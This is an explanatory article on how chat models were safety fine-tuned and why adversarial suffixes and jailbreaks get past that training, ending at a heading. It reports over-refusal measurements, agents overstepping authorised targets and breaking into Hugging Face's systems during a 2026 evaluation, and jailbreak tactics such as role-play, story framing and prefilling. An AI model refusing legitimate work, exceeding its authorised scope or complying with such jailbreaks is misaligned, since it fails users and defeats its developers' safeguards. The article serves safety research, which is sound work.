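# Safety fine-tuning of language models and its vulnerability to adversarial suffixes: what was known around 2023

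## How chat models were taught to refuse, and what an adversarial suffix is

Safety fine-tuning is the part of a chatbot's training that teaches it to decline harmful requests. Developers start with a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, and train it further on examples and human judgements until it answers questions helpfully and refuses requests for things like fraudulent emails or weapon-making instructions. By 2023 the leading chatbots (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard) had all gone through some version of this training, and they generally refused when asked outright for something plainly harmful. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) then presented an automatic method for finding adversarial suffixes. These are short strings of text, usually resembling gibberish, that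 made the model comply when added after a harmful request.

### The base model

A language model handles text as tokens: whole words, pieces of words, single characters. The list of possible tokens is fixed before training starts. Llama 2, a family of models whose weights Meta released in July 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. It splits every number into single digits and falls back on raw bytes for characters outside its list, as Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, explain. Given a sequence of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one, $p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})$. To produce a reply, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. The probability of a whole continuation of $H$ tokens is then a product:

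$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Each token of a reply becomes part of the input for every later token, so a model that has begun its reply with "Sure" is continuing a different text from one that has begun with an apology.

Pretraining adjusts a network's weights so that it gives high probability to the token that actually came next in an enormous body of text (two trillion tokens for Llama 2). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the Llama 2 base model as a tool for text completion. If a user types in a question, the model may continue with an answer or with a second question, as on an exam paper. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls the pretraining objective misaligned, because predicting the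 next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

Meta also did not remove unpleasant material from the pretraining text. A classifier for hateful language gave about 0.2 per cent of the documents a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. Touvron and colleagues kept these documents partly because they had observed that models trained on less aggressively filtered text needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe later. When refusal training began, the model therefore still had whatever ability to write about fraud or explosives it had gained in pretraining.

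Closing this gap is usually called alignment. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Alignment*, trace it back to worries about machines pursuing purposes their makers never intended, and find no agreed definition among researchers. In work on chatbots, it mostly means making sure that a model does not generate harmful content, the narrow sense that Zou and colleagues adopt.

### Demonstrations, preferences, reinforcement

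OpenAI trained InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues described in March 2022, with a three-stage method that most developers followed over the next two years.

The first is supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning, on demonstrations. People write requests together with the replies they want, and the model trains on these by the same next-token method as before. In Meta's version, the loss counts only the tokens of the reply, so the model is trained to answer the request and not to predict it. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. Meta stopped collecting at 27,540 examples because it found that a modest number of careful ones worked better than the millions available from third parties. These datasets are tiny compared with two trillion tokens of pretraining, which is one reason for the later argument over how much alignment changes a model.

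Next comes a reward model. Writing good replies is slow work, and choosing between two replies is quicker, so annotators compare. At OpenAI they ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, which yields between six and thirty-six pairwise comparisons each time. A second network, itself a language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number, then learns to score replies so that the preferred one comes out higher. For a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, its loss is

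$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the reward model gives the annotator's choice a probability of one half, and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred reply scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The score approximates human judgement imperfectly. Annotators at OpenAI agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. On Meta's safety test set, its safety reward model gave the higher score to the reply annotators preferred in only 64.5 per cent of all pairs, though it did so in 94 per cent of the pairs where they had marked one reply as significantly better.

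In the last stage the model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the weights towards higher scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The objective that Ouyang and colleagues maximised is, in slightly simplified notation,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\phi}\!\left[\,r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pre}}}\big[\log\pi_\phi(x)\big]$$

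The prompts $x$ come from a dataset $D$. The model in training is $\pi_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, and $y$ is a reply it generates. The reward model gives that reply the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. The logarithm compares the reply's probability under the model in training with its probability under the frozen copy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily a difference is penalized. Averaged over the model's own replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The last term, with weight $\gamma$, rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text $D_{\mathrm{pre}}$. OpenAI added it because RLHF had lowered the model's scores on some standard language tasks. Many later recipes, including Meta's, omit it.

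The KL penalty exists because the reward model is imperfect. A model trained hard against it will find replies that score well but that people dislike, and keeping the model close to its starting point limits how far this can go. The probability of a reply is a product over its tokens, so the penalty is a sum over tokens, and tokens that both models find equally likely add nothing to it. Suppose the starting model opens its reply to some harmful request with a refusal one time in a hundred, and the trained model does so every time. If the trained model continues from each opening as the starting model would, the penalty is $\beta$ times the logarithm of 100, about $4.6\beta$, however long the reply. Meta set $\beta$ to 0.01 for its two smaller Llama 2 models, which makes the penalty 0.046. This is small compared with the rewards, which Meta had rescaled to balance with the penalty. So the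 objective allows training to change the model's behaviour completely by changing only how it chooses the first few words. Whether real fine-tuning works this way is an empirical question, and researchers took some time to study it.

Unlike OpenAI, Meta added a step before PPO in which its largest model generated several answers to each prompt and was fine-tuned on the one with the highest reward. Meta also trained its smaller chat models on the largest model's answers. Llama 2-Chat 7B, the version that outside researchers attacked most often, therefore learnt to refuse partly by copying a bigger model's refusals.

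### Where the refusals come from

Little in this pipeline is specific to safety. A model refuses if the demonstrations contain refusals and the preferences favour them, and InstructGPT's training did not encourage refusals. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues had their annotators prioritise helpfulness during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. They left the harder design decision of when to refuse to future work.

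By July 2023 Meta had made that decision and described it in unusual detail. Annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke a bad reply, each combining a topic with a style of asking. The topics were crime, hateful or harmful conduct, and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. The styles included role play, false premises, appeals to authority, metaphor, misspelling and languages other than English. For each prompt, the annotator also wrote the reply the model should have given. In one mild published example, the user asks for a brutal roast with swearing, and the written reply apologises, declines and suggests constructive feedback instead. After a few thousand of these demonstrations, Meta switched entirely to training on preferences, because the model was already writing more detailed safe replies than the average annotator.

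At that point annotators again wrote a provoking prompt, but now picked the safest of several replies. In 18 per cent of the resulting pairs only the preferred reply was safe; in 47 per cent both were safe, and in 35 per cent both were unsafe. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, reasoning that a single score would muddle two aims that sometimes conflict. During reinforcement learning, the reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety model scored the reply below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's test set, 89 per cent of the replies below that threshold were unsafe, but it caught only 55 per cent of the unsafe replies.

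Another technique, context distillation, produces refusals without an annotator. Meta put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a risky prompt and collected the model's more careful reply. If the safety reward model scored this reply higher than the old one, Meta trained the model to give it without the added sentence. The method produced needless refusals on harmless prompts, so Meta used it only on risky ones.

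Touvron and colleagues thought that thorough RLHF "may make the model more robust to jailbreak attempts". They were right to be cautious, because every style of request they name is one that a person would think of typing.

### What the model receives

A chat model, like its base model, only continues a sequence of tokens. The software around it turns a conversation into one such sequence using a chat template, a fixed arrangement of marker tokens around the messages. Llama 2's template, as Meta lists it, has one pair of markers around each user message and another around the optional system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions. In PyTorch's *Llama2ChatTemplate* example, the system message describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, the user asks what to see in Paris, and the reply starts directly after the marker that closes the user's message. Other templates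 add a marker to show that the assistant's turn has begun; Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists Llama among the models that do without one.

The user controls only the text between the user markers. The system message comes before this text, and the closing marker comes after it, followed by the model's reply. An adversarial suffix comes at the end of the user's text, so it is nearly the last thing in the sequence before the reply begins.

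### Jailbreaks, access and success rates

A jailbreak is any input that gets a safety-tuned model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The practice began soon after ChatGPT's launch, when users shared hand-written prompts on blogs and social media, often role-playing scenarios or hypotheticals. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes jailbreaks, which often aim to get a correct answer that the developer would rather withhold, from attacks on classifiers, which aim to get a wrong answer.

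An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens added after a user's unchanged request to jailbreak a model. An optimiser chooses the tokens, and in Zou and colleagues' method it does so by raising the probability that the reply opens with agreement. A suffix is universal if the same string works after many different requests.

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. White-box access means having the model's weights, which allow the attacker to compute gradients, the direction and rate at which the output changes as the input changes. Anyone who downloads Llama 2-Chat has white-box access. Black-box access means seeing only the model's replies, as with ChatGPT or Claude. An attacker with black-box access can build an input using an open model and try it on the closed one. If it works there too, the attack has transferred.

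The attack success rate is the share of test requests that an attack gets a model to comply with. It depends on what counts as compliance and how many tries are allowed. For their list of harmful strings, Zou and colleagues required the model to output the exact string. For their list of harmful instructions, they counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction, which sometimes took a human to judge. They took one fixed reply per prompt from ChatGPT, but drew eight from Google's PaLM-2 and counted a success if any of the eight complied. A model that complied on 10 per cent of draws, independently each time, would score 10 per cent with one draw and 57 per cent with eight, so rates need to be compared carefully across models and papers.

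### Attacks on images, and why text looked safer

Adversarial suffixes belong to an older class of attacks. In 2013 two groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, independently found that small, deliberate changes to an input could make a machine-learning model err. The standard example is an image classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign after an attacker slightly alters the picture. An attacker who has the model's weights can easily find such a change by computing the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to every pixel and shifting each pixel a little in the direction that raises the error. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and, after each, brings the image back within a fixed limit on total change, so that a person would not notice the alteration. Defenders relied mainly on adversarial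 training, which adds such images to the training set, and attackers adapted to each defence. Zou and colleagues observed that, ten years later, developers almost never used the best defences in practice because they required too much computation, lowered accuracy on ordinary images, and protected against only a narrow kind of attack.

Text seemed harder to attack than images because it is made of discrete tokens. An attacker can make a pixel one shade darker and barely change the picture, but cannot change a token slightly. The network converts each token to a list of numbers, so gradients exist, but a small step along the gradient lands between tokens, on a point that no typed text can produce. The attacker has to swap whole tokens and search among combinations, and there are about $10^{45}$ possible strings of just ten tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary. Earlier attacks on language software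 mostly used misspellings, substituted words and inserted sentences. According to Zou and colleagues, automatic search had worked poorly against aligned chat models until then, and Carlini and colleagues had reported in *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?* (2023) that they could not produce reliable attacks that way.

Attackers had more freedom with chatbots than with images. Noise in an image has to stay small because somebody might look at the image, but the person attacking a chatbot is its user, so the message doesn't have to look natural to anyone else.

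### Publications from March to December 2023

- March: OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*.
- April: *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, by Wolf, Wies and colleagues.
- May: *LIMA*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, on fine-tuning with very few examples.
- June: the paper by Carlini and colleagues on whether aligned networks withstand adversarial inputs.
- July: *Jailbroken*, by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt; the Llama 2 paper by Touvron and colleagues; and, at the end of the month, the suffix attack of Zou and colleagues.
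- September: *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, by Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, and the alignment survey by Shen and colleagues.
- October: *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, by Chao, Robey and colleagues; *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues; and the survey of attacks by Shayegani and colleagues.
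- December: *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, by Lin, Ravichander and colleagues.

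## What developers measured before release

Most of the early evidence that refusal training worked came from the companies that did the training. Their tests were much like the training itself. People wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful replies, which developers call red teaming, and other people, or a model trained to imitate human judgements, scored the replies.

### Crowdworkers as attackers

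In April 2022 Anthropic described a chat model that it had trained by RLHF to be helpful and harmless (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a 52-billion-parameter model and chose between two replies at every turn. On the helpfulness task they chose the better reply. On the red-teaming task they tried to get help with a harmful plan, such as a bank robbery, or to provoke abusive language, and chose the worse reply. The core dataset held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Anthropic trained its reward models, which it calls preference models, on both sets.

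To compare the finished models, crowdworkers chatted with two at once and picked the reply they preferred. Bai and colleagues turned the win rates into Elo scores, the rating system that chess players use. If one model leads another by $\Delta$ points, it should win a fraction

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

of the comparisons. Level models split them evenly, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent. Models trained only for helpfulness proved "far easier to red-team" than models trained for both aims, and the models trained for both were still very helpful. But Elo scores only rank models against one another, and a ranking doesn't reveal how often even the best of them does something harmful.

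The judgements behind the ranking were also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63 per cent of the time. In one comparison that Anthropic staff wrote by hand, the preference models scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections much higher than an admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues concluded that preference models are "not adversarially robust". This matters because these models supply the reward used to train the chat model to refuse.

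Anthropic's next study looked at whether models become harder to attack as they grow. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks from 324 American crowdworkers on models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four versions:

- a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt;
- the same model with 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant;
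- a version that wrote 16 replies and kept the two that a preference model scored as least harmful, a method called rejection sampling;
- a version trained by RLHF.

The workers did not know which version they were attacking. Afterwards they rated their own success from 0 to 4, and the preference model separately scored the model's worst reply in the conversation.

The paper's abstract reports that the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other versions showed no such trend. That result is based on the preference model's scores. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version. RLHF training had pushed up the preference model's scores, and Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they expected the RLHF models to do well on this measure by design. The workers' ratings are also shaky. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 attacks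 again, their agreement with one another and with the original attacker was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The evidence that larger RLHF models resist attack better is therefore weaker than the abstract suggests.

Models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, but Ganguli and colleagues thought they were often harmless because they were evasive. No version was safe throughout. Rejection sampling and RLHF both lowered the average harmfulness of replies but left many harmful ones in the tail of the distribution.

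### Written rules in place of human labels

Anthropic then tried to train harmlessness without any human labels of harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started from a model trained only to be helpful, which would answer harmful requests. They gave it red-teaming prompts, then asked it to criticise each reply according to a written principle and rewrite it. In a published example, the model first recommends a made-up app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and after one revision calls this an invasion of privacy and advises against it. These steps can be repeated several times, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of about ten. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final revisions.

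In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of replies to harmful prompts, and a language model picked the one that better satisfied a principle. Anthropic combined these choices with human labels for helpfulness, trained a preference model on the combined data and used it as the reward. Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than ones trained on human labels of harm. Bai and colleagues described the assistant modestly, as "relatively harmless". They had told the workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which helps a model trained to explain its objections.

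OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that a model could still give advice on committing crimes after RLHF, and could also refuse innocent requests, where the instructions to human labellers had been too vague. When training GPT-4, OpenAI therefore supplemented human preferences with rule-based reward models, which are GPT-4 classifiers that follow a written rubric. The classifier sorts each reply into categories such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content, or a safe answer, and the category determines an additional reward during PPO. The model earns reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests known to be safe. To sharpen the boundary, OpenAI also had its models rewrite disallowed requests into very similar requests that were allowed.

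OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and that it followed OpenAI's policy 29 per cent more often on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence fragments from the web for the model to continue, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 per cent of the time, compared with 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5.

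The 82 per cent figure is a relative reduction in compliance. If GPT-3.5 had complied with 20 requests in 100, GPT-4 would have complied with three or four. Because the two models also differ in their pretraining, the figure measures how much better GPT-4 behaved on OpenAI's test prompts but does not isolate the effect of refusal training.

### Meta's raters and red teams

Touvron and colleagues at Meta isolated the effect of safety data on Llama 2 by training six versions of the model on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose, the worst scores gradually disappeared and the helpfulness score stayed level. But Meta's own reward models did the scoring, so the experiment has the same circularity as Anthropic's harmlessness scores.

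Meta used human raters for its final comparison of Llama 2-Chat with other chatbots. Its staff collected 1,351 single prompts and 623 longer conversations, based on the risk categories used to write the training prompts. Three raters scored each reply from 1 (severe safety violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful), and a reply counted as a violation if a majority gave it a 1 or 2. The raters mostly agreed. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was comparable to or lower than those of ChatGPT and three open models, Falcon, MPT and Vicuna. All the models produced more violations in long conversations than in response to single prompts. Touvron and colleagues warned that the result depended on the prompt set, the review guidelines and the individual raters. They also noted that Falcon did well partly because its replies were only a sentence or two long, which left little room for violations.

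Meta also measured how much effort it took to attack the model. More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, attacked successive versions, and Touvron and colleagues counted how many prompts drew a violating reply per person per hour. For the 7B model, the number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, so the average time a red teamer needed to find a violation rose from about half an hour to more than two hours. Each new version also blocked, on average, 90 per cent of the prompts that had worked in earlier rounds. This is good evidence that the model became harder for people to break, but they could still break it. At the final rate, 350 people would find nearly 160 violating prompts in an hour.

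### Needless refusal

A chatbot that refused every request would score perfectly on all these tests of harm. Anthropic's first helpful-and-harmless assistant was somewhat prone to refusing too much, because its crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages. It often refused to answer controversial questions, and one objectionable message could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues gave this evasiveness as one reason for developing Constitutional AI. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 similarly declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while the release version discouraged smoking but suggested some places to look.

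Touvron and colleagues at Meta measured false refusals, which they defined as declining a legitimate request because of an irrelevant safety concern. They trained a classifier to detect refusals and used it to test the model on ordinary helpfulness prompts and on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. The false refusal rate rose on both sets as they added safety data to training. With all the safety data included, it was still only about 0.05 per cent on the ordinary prompts but much higher on the 210 borderline prompts. They noted that the model had trouble with harmless prompts containing words like "bomb", and conceded that in some instances "our safety tuning goes too far".

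Röttger and colleagues built *XSTest* (2023), a test suite for exaggerated safety, in which a model refuses safe requests, and found this failure in several of the best models of the time. They attributed it to lexical overfitting, meaning that a model reacts too strongly to particular words and phrases. Of the two Llama 2 set-ups they compared, one readily explained how to blow up a balloon or hammer in a tack, while the other, which was generally more cautious, replied that such questions were not meaningful. Changing the system prompt shifted this behaviour but never reliably gave adequate safety without exaggerated safety.

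A model that refuses because of certain words might also fail to refuse harmful requests that don't contain them. XSTest's findings on needless refusal can't establish this, but Meta's red teamers had seen something like it in early versions of Llama 2-Chat. One reported that the best approach to any attack was to hide the request in language that was "positive, progressive, and empowering". Another found that the model would produce content it otherwise withheld if asked for a song or a story. Meta used the findings in further training, so later versions probably handled these tricks better.

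### Average prompts and worst-case prompts

The developers reported that some jailbreaks still worked. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's own staff had found successful attacks that were missing from their dataset of 38,961. In these "roleplay attacks", staff got the RLHF model to play a malevolent character. OpenAI published examples of jailbreaks that worked on the released GPT-4 and wrote that its models were "still quite brittle" after RLHF. Training on people's attempts to get around the refusals had helped but did "not fully solve the problem". OpenAI recommended that developers also monitor for abuse, because fine-tuning can modify a model's behaviour but the capabilities of the pretrained model, including its potential to generate harmful content, "remain latent".

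These admissions fit with the good test results because the tests measured something else. Let $v(x)$ be the probability that a model gives a violating reply to the input $x$. A violation rate estimates the average of $v(x)$ over a distribution $Q$ of prompts that testers write, and an attacker is interested in the largest value of $v(x)$ over the set $A$ of all the inputs that the model accepts:

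$$\text{average}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[v(x)]\qquad\text{worst case}=\max_{x\in A}v(x)$$

If Llama 2-Chat had produced no violations on the 1,974 prompts in Meta's human evaluation, Meta could have been fairly confident that no more than one or two prompts in a thousand would lead to one, provided that new prompts resembled the old ones. If the true violation rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no violations would be $(1-p)^{1974}$, which drops below 5 per cent once $p$ exceeds about 0.15 per cent.

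Suppose that some string of ten tokens makes the model comply with every harmful request. No tester would type it by chance, so the measured violation rate would be the same whether or not it existed. Testing more prompts of the same kind would estimate the average violation rate more precisely but still not find the string. An attacker with the model's weights can search for it directly, and once it is found, anyone can copy it.

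Evidence for this gap existed before anyone attacked chatbots with suffixes. Anthropic had previously found that putting examples of good behaviour in the prompt made its models much less toxic on the fixed fragments of RealToxicityPrompts. When Ganguli and colleagues had people attack models with the same protection in live conversation, the attackers succeeded about as often as they did against plain models. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that the fixed prompts may be less adversarial than a person in conversation. An optimiser is more adversarial than a person. Ganguli and colleagues knew of the research on inputs found by automatic search, but treated it as a different kind of attack because such inputs often seem arbitrary and unintelligible to humans.

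Averages over human-written prompts are useful because most chatbot users are not attacking the model, and the average is close to the rate of harmful replies they would see. The tests of 2022 and 2023 support the claim that safety fine-tuning made harmful replies much rarer, both in ordinary use and in conversations with people moderately determined to elicit them. They provide almost no evidence about attackers who can search for prompts that get past the fine-tuning.

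### How the system cards of 2026 test refusals

System cards are documents in which developers describe a model's risks and the tests they ran. They still include the simple test of direct harmful requests, but by 2025 it barely distinguished one model from the next. That year, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave a harmless response to 98.76 per cent of requests that violated its policies, up from 97.27 per cent for Claude Opus 4. Developers now also test whether models refuse benign requests. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08 per cent of them, with a margin of error of 0.09 points. OpenAI reports both kinds of test on its public evaluations page. An automatic grader checks its models for unsafe output and, separately, for needless refusal, on a standard set of prompts and a harder "challenge" set.

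Developers have since added more difficult tests. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) describes how safety evaluation expanded over the previous three years to include hand-written jailbreaks, automated prompt optimisation, collections of harmful requests, and platforms that combine fixed and adversarial prompts. Anthropic (2026) introduced "higher-difficulty assessments" of its safeguards with Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Its card for Claude Opus 5 covers multi-turn conversations, where Meta had found more violations in 2023. There is still a trade-off with needless refusal. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. The same card reports slightly worse resistance to prefilling, where the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply.

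Some tests now separate what a model can do from what its safeguards allow. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity evaluations of Claude Opus 4.8 with and without safeguards. Without safeguards, the model was somewhat more capable than Claude Opus 4.7 on most of the evaluations. With safeguards, the two performed about the same. Testing without safeguards is one way to measure the latent capability that OpenAI had warned about in 2023.

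The biggest change is that developers now use automated attackers themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes intensive automated red teaming to find universal jailbreaks against the safeguards of GPT-5.6, which preceded GPT-6 Astra. Refusal training is now one layer among several, along with classifiers that monitor the system and later detection of abuse. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are much more informative about attackers than a violation rate on ordinary prompts, but they are still averages over jailbreaks that OpenAI already had.

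Other new tests look at actions instead of replies. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to the card's alignment section that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

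## Theoretical arguments about the limits of safety fine-tuning

The developers' tests left open whether some input could cause misbehaviour in a model that behaves well on nearly every prompt people write. In April 2023, three months before Zou and colleagues published their suffixes, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery et al., 2023) argued that such inputs must exist. Under certain assumptions, its proof applies to any model whose training has made bad behaviour rare without eliminating it.

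### Behavior Expectation Bounds

Wolf and colleagues call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds. It starts with a function $B$ that gives every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for one kind of behaviour, such as politeness. A model's behaviour score after a prompt $s$ is the average score of the next sentence it might write:

$$B_P(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s)}\,[B(s')]$$

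Here $P$ is the model's probability distribution over text. Wolf and colleagues then write this distribution as a mixture of an ill-behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

One can picture a language model's output as the work of a single author, chosen at random before the writing starts. With probability $\alpha$ the author is ill-behaved, and otherwise well-behaved. The idea comes from pretraining, where a model learns to imitate both polite and abusive sources. In this picture, safety fine-tuning reduces $\alpha$.

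The theorem needs three conditions:

- $\alpha$, the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt, must be greater than zero.
- $\beta$ measures how easily a reader could tell the two components apart. When $P_-$ writes a text, each new sentence must on average add more than $\beta$ to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio $P_-/P_+$. This average is a KL divergence, the same measure that serves as a penalty in RLHF.
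- $\gamma$ is a negative number, and the ill-behaved component must score $\gamma$ or lower after every possible prompt.

Under these conditions, for any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a prompt of

$$n=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences after which the whole model scores below $\gamma+\varepsilon$. In other words, the model behaves almost as badly as its worst part. Because the length depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$, making the bad component a thousand times rarer only adds a fixed number of sentences.

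The proof rests on Bayes' rule. Let $w(s)$ be the weight of the ill-behaved component once the model has received the prompt $s$. Then

$$\frac{w(s)}{1-w(s)}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

A prompt that the ill-behaved author might well have written, and the well-behaved author almost certainly would not have, shifts the weight towards the ill-behaved one. The model's next sentence then comes from $P_-$ with probability $w(s)$. To show that a strong enough prompt exists, let $P_-$ write $n$ sentences. The $\beta$ condition makes the average log-likelihood ratio greater than $\beta n$, and at least one text must do as well as the average, so some text has a ratio above $e^{\beta n}$. Wolf and colleagues also show that after a prompt $s$, the model's score differs from that of $P_-$ by at most

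$$2\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}$$

If the prompt is long enough to bring $P_+(s)/P_-(s)$ below $\alpha\varepsilon/4$, the difference is less than $\varepsilon$. Solving for $n$ gives the bound.

### A worked example

Suppose the ill-behaved component has a prior weight of one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as likely under $P_-$ as under $P_+$. The odds then grow as follows.

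| Sentences in the prompt | Odds on the ill-behaved component | Its weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.022 to 1 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 0.16 to 1 | 14% |
| 7 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 8 | 8.9 to 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 485 to 1 | 99.8% |

The model's behavior barely changes over the first few sentences, then flips over a span of about three sentences. If the prior weight were one in a trillion, the point of even odds would move from about seven sentences to about fourteen.

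Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to some common protections, under slightly stronger assumptions. If the developer puts a system message before the user's text, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the length of that message. An attacker needs more text in total in a conversation than in a single prompt, because the model's own refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved component. If the developer generates $k$ replies and shows only the best, the required length rises by $\log k/\beta$, or about three and a half sentences for a thousand replies in the example.

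### Checks on Llama 2

In a later revision, Wolf and colleagues tested the framework on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody knows how to extract a true $P_-$ from a network, so they used a copy of the chat model fine-tuned on statements that display one kind of bad behaviour as a substitute. They reported results for two behaviours, agreeableness and hostility to immigration.

They first measured how much the copy and the original chat model diverged as both read increasingly long text written by the copy. For agreeableness, the divergence stayed above about 20, so $\beta$ was roughly 20 and each sentence multiplied the odds by hundreds of millions. For hostility to immigration, $\beta$ was about half as large.

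The researchers then fed the chat model prompts written by a fine-tuned copy, generated 32 replies after each sentence, and classified the replies by hand. The chat model's behaviour broke down after a few sentences, close to the three they had estimated from the divergence between the two models. Llama 2's default system message delayed this by about one sentence.

According to the appendix, the two experiments used different copies, which weakens this result. The first copy was trained on statements separated by full stops and line breaks, and its text did not break the chat model. Wolf and colleagues wanted this outcome because the chat model was standing in for $P_+$. The second copy was trained on statements separated by the markers that Llama 2's chat template puts around a user's message, and its prompts did break the chat model. Several sentences of bad text were therefore not enough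 on their own, and the formatting mattered a great deal. The mixture picture can accommodate this by assigning the two copies different weights inside the chat model, but it offers no way to predict which copy would succeed.

The base model, Llama 2 13B, produced the bad behaviour after a single sentence. Its estimated $\beta$ was 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's in the same kind of test. Wolf and colleagues suggest that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish, which would help an attacker. If fine-tuning cut $\alpha$ from one in a hundred to one in ten billion, $\log(1/\alpha)$ would grow fivefold, and a fivefold rise in $\beta$ would cancel the gain exactly. Wolf and colleagues leave their claim about RLHF as a conjecture, and tests of two behaviours in one pair of models are too few to settle it.

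### Is a real model such a mixture?

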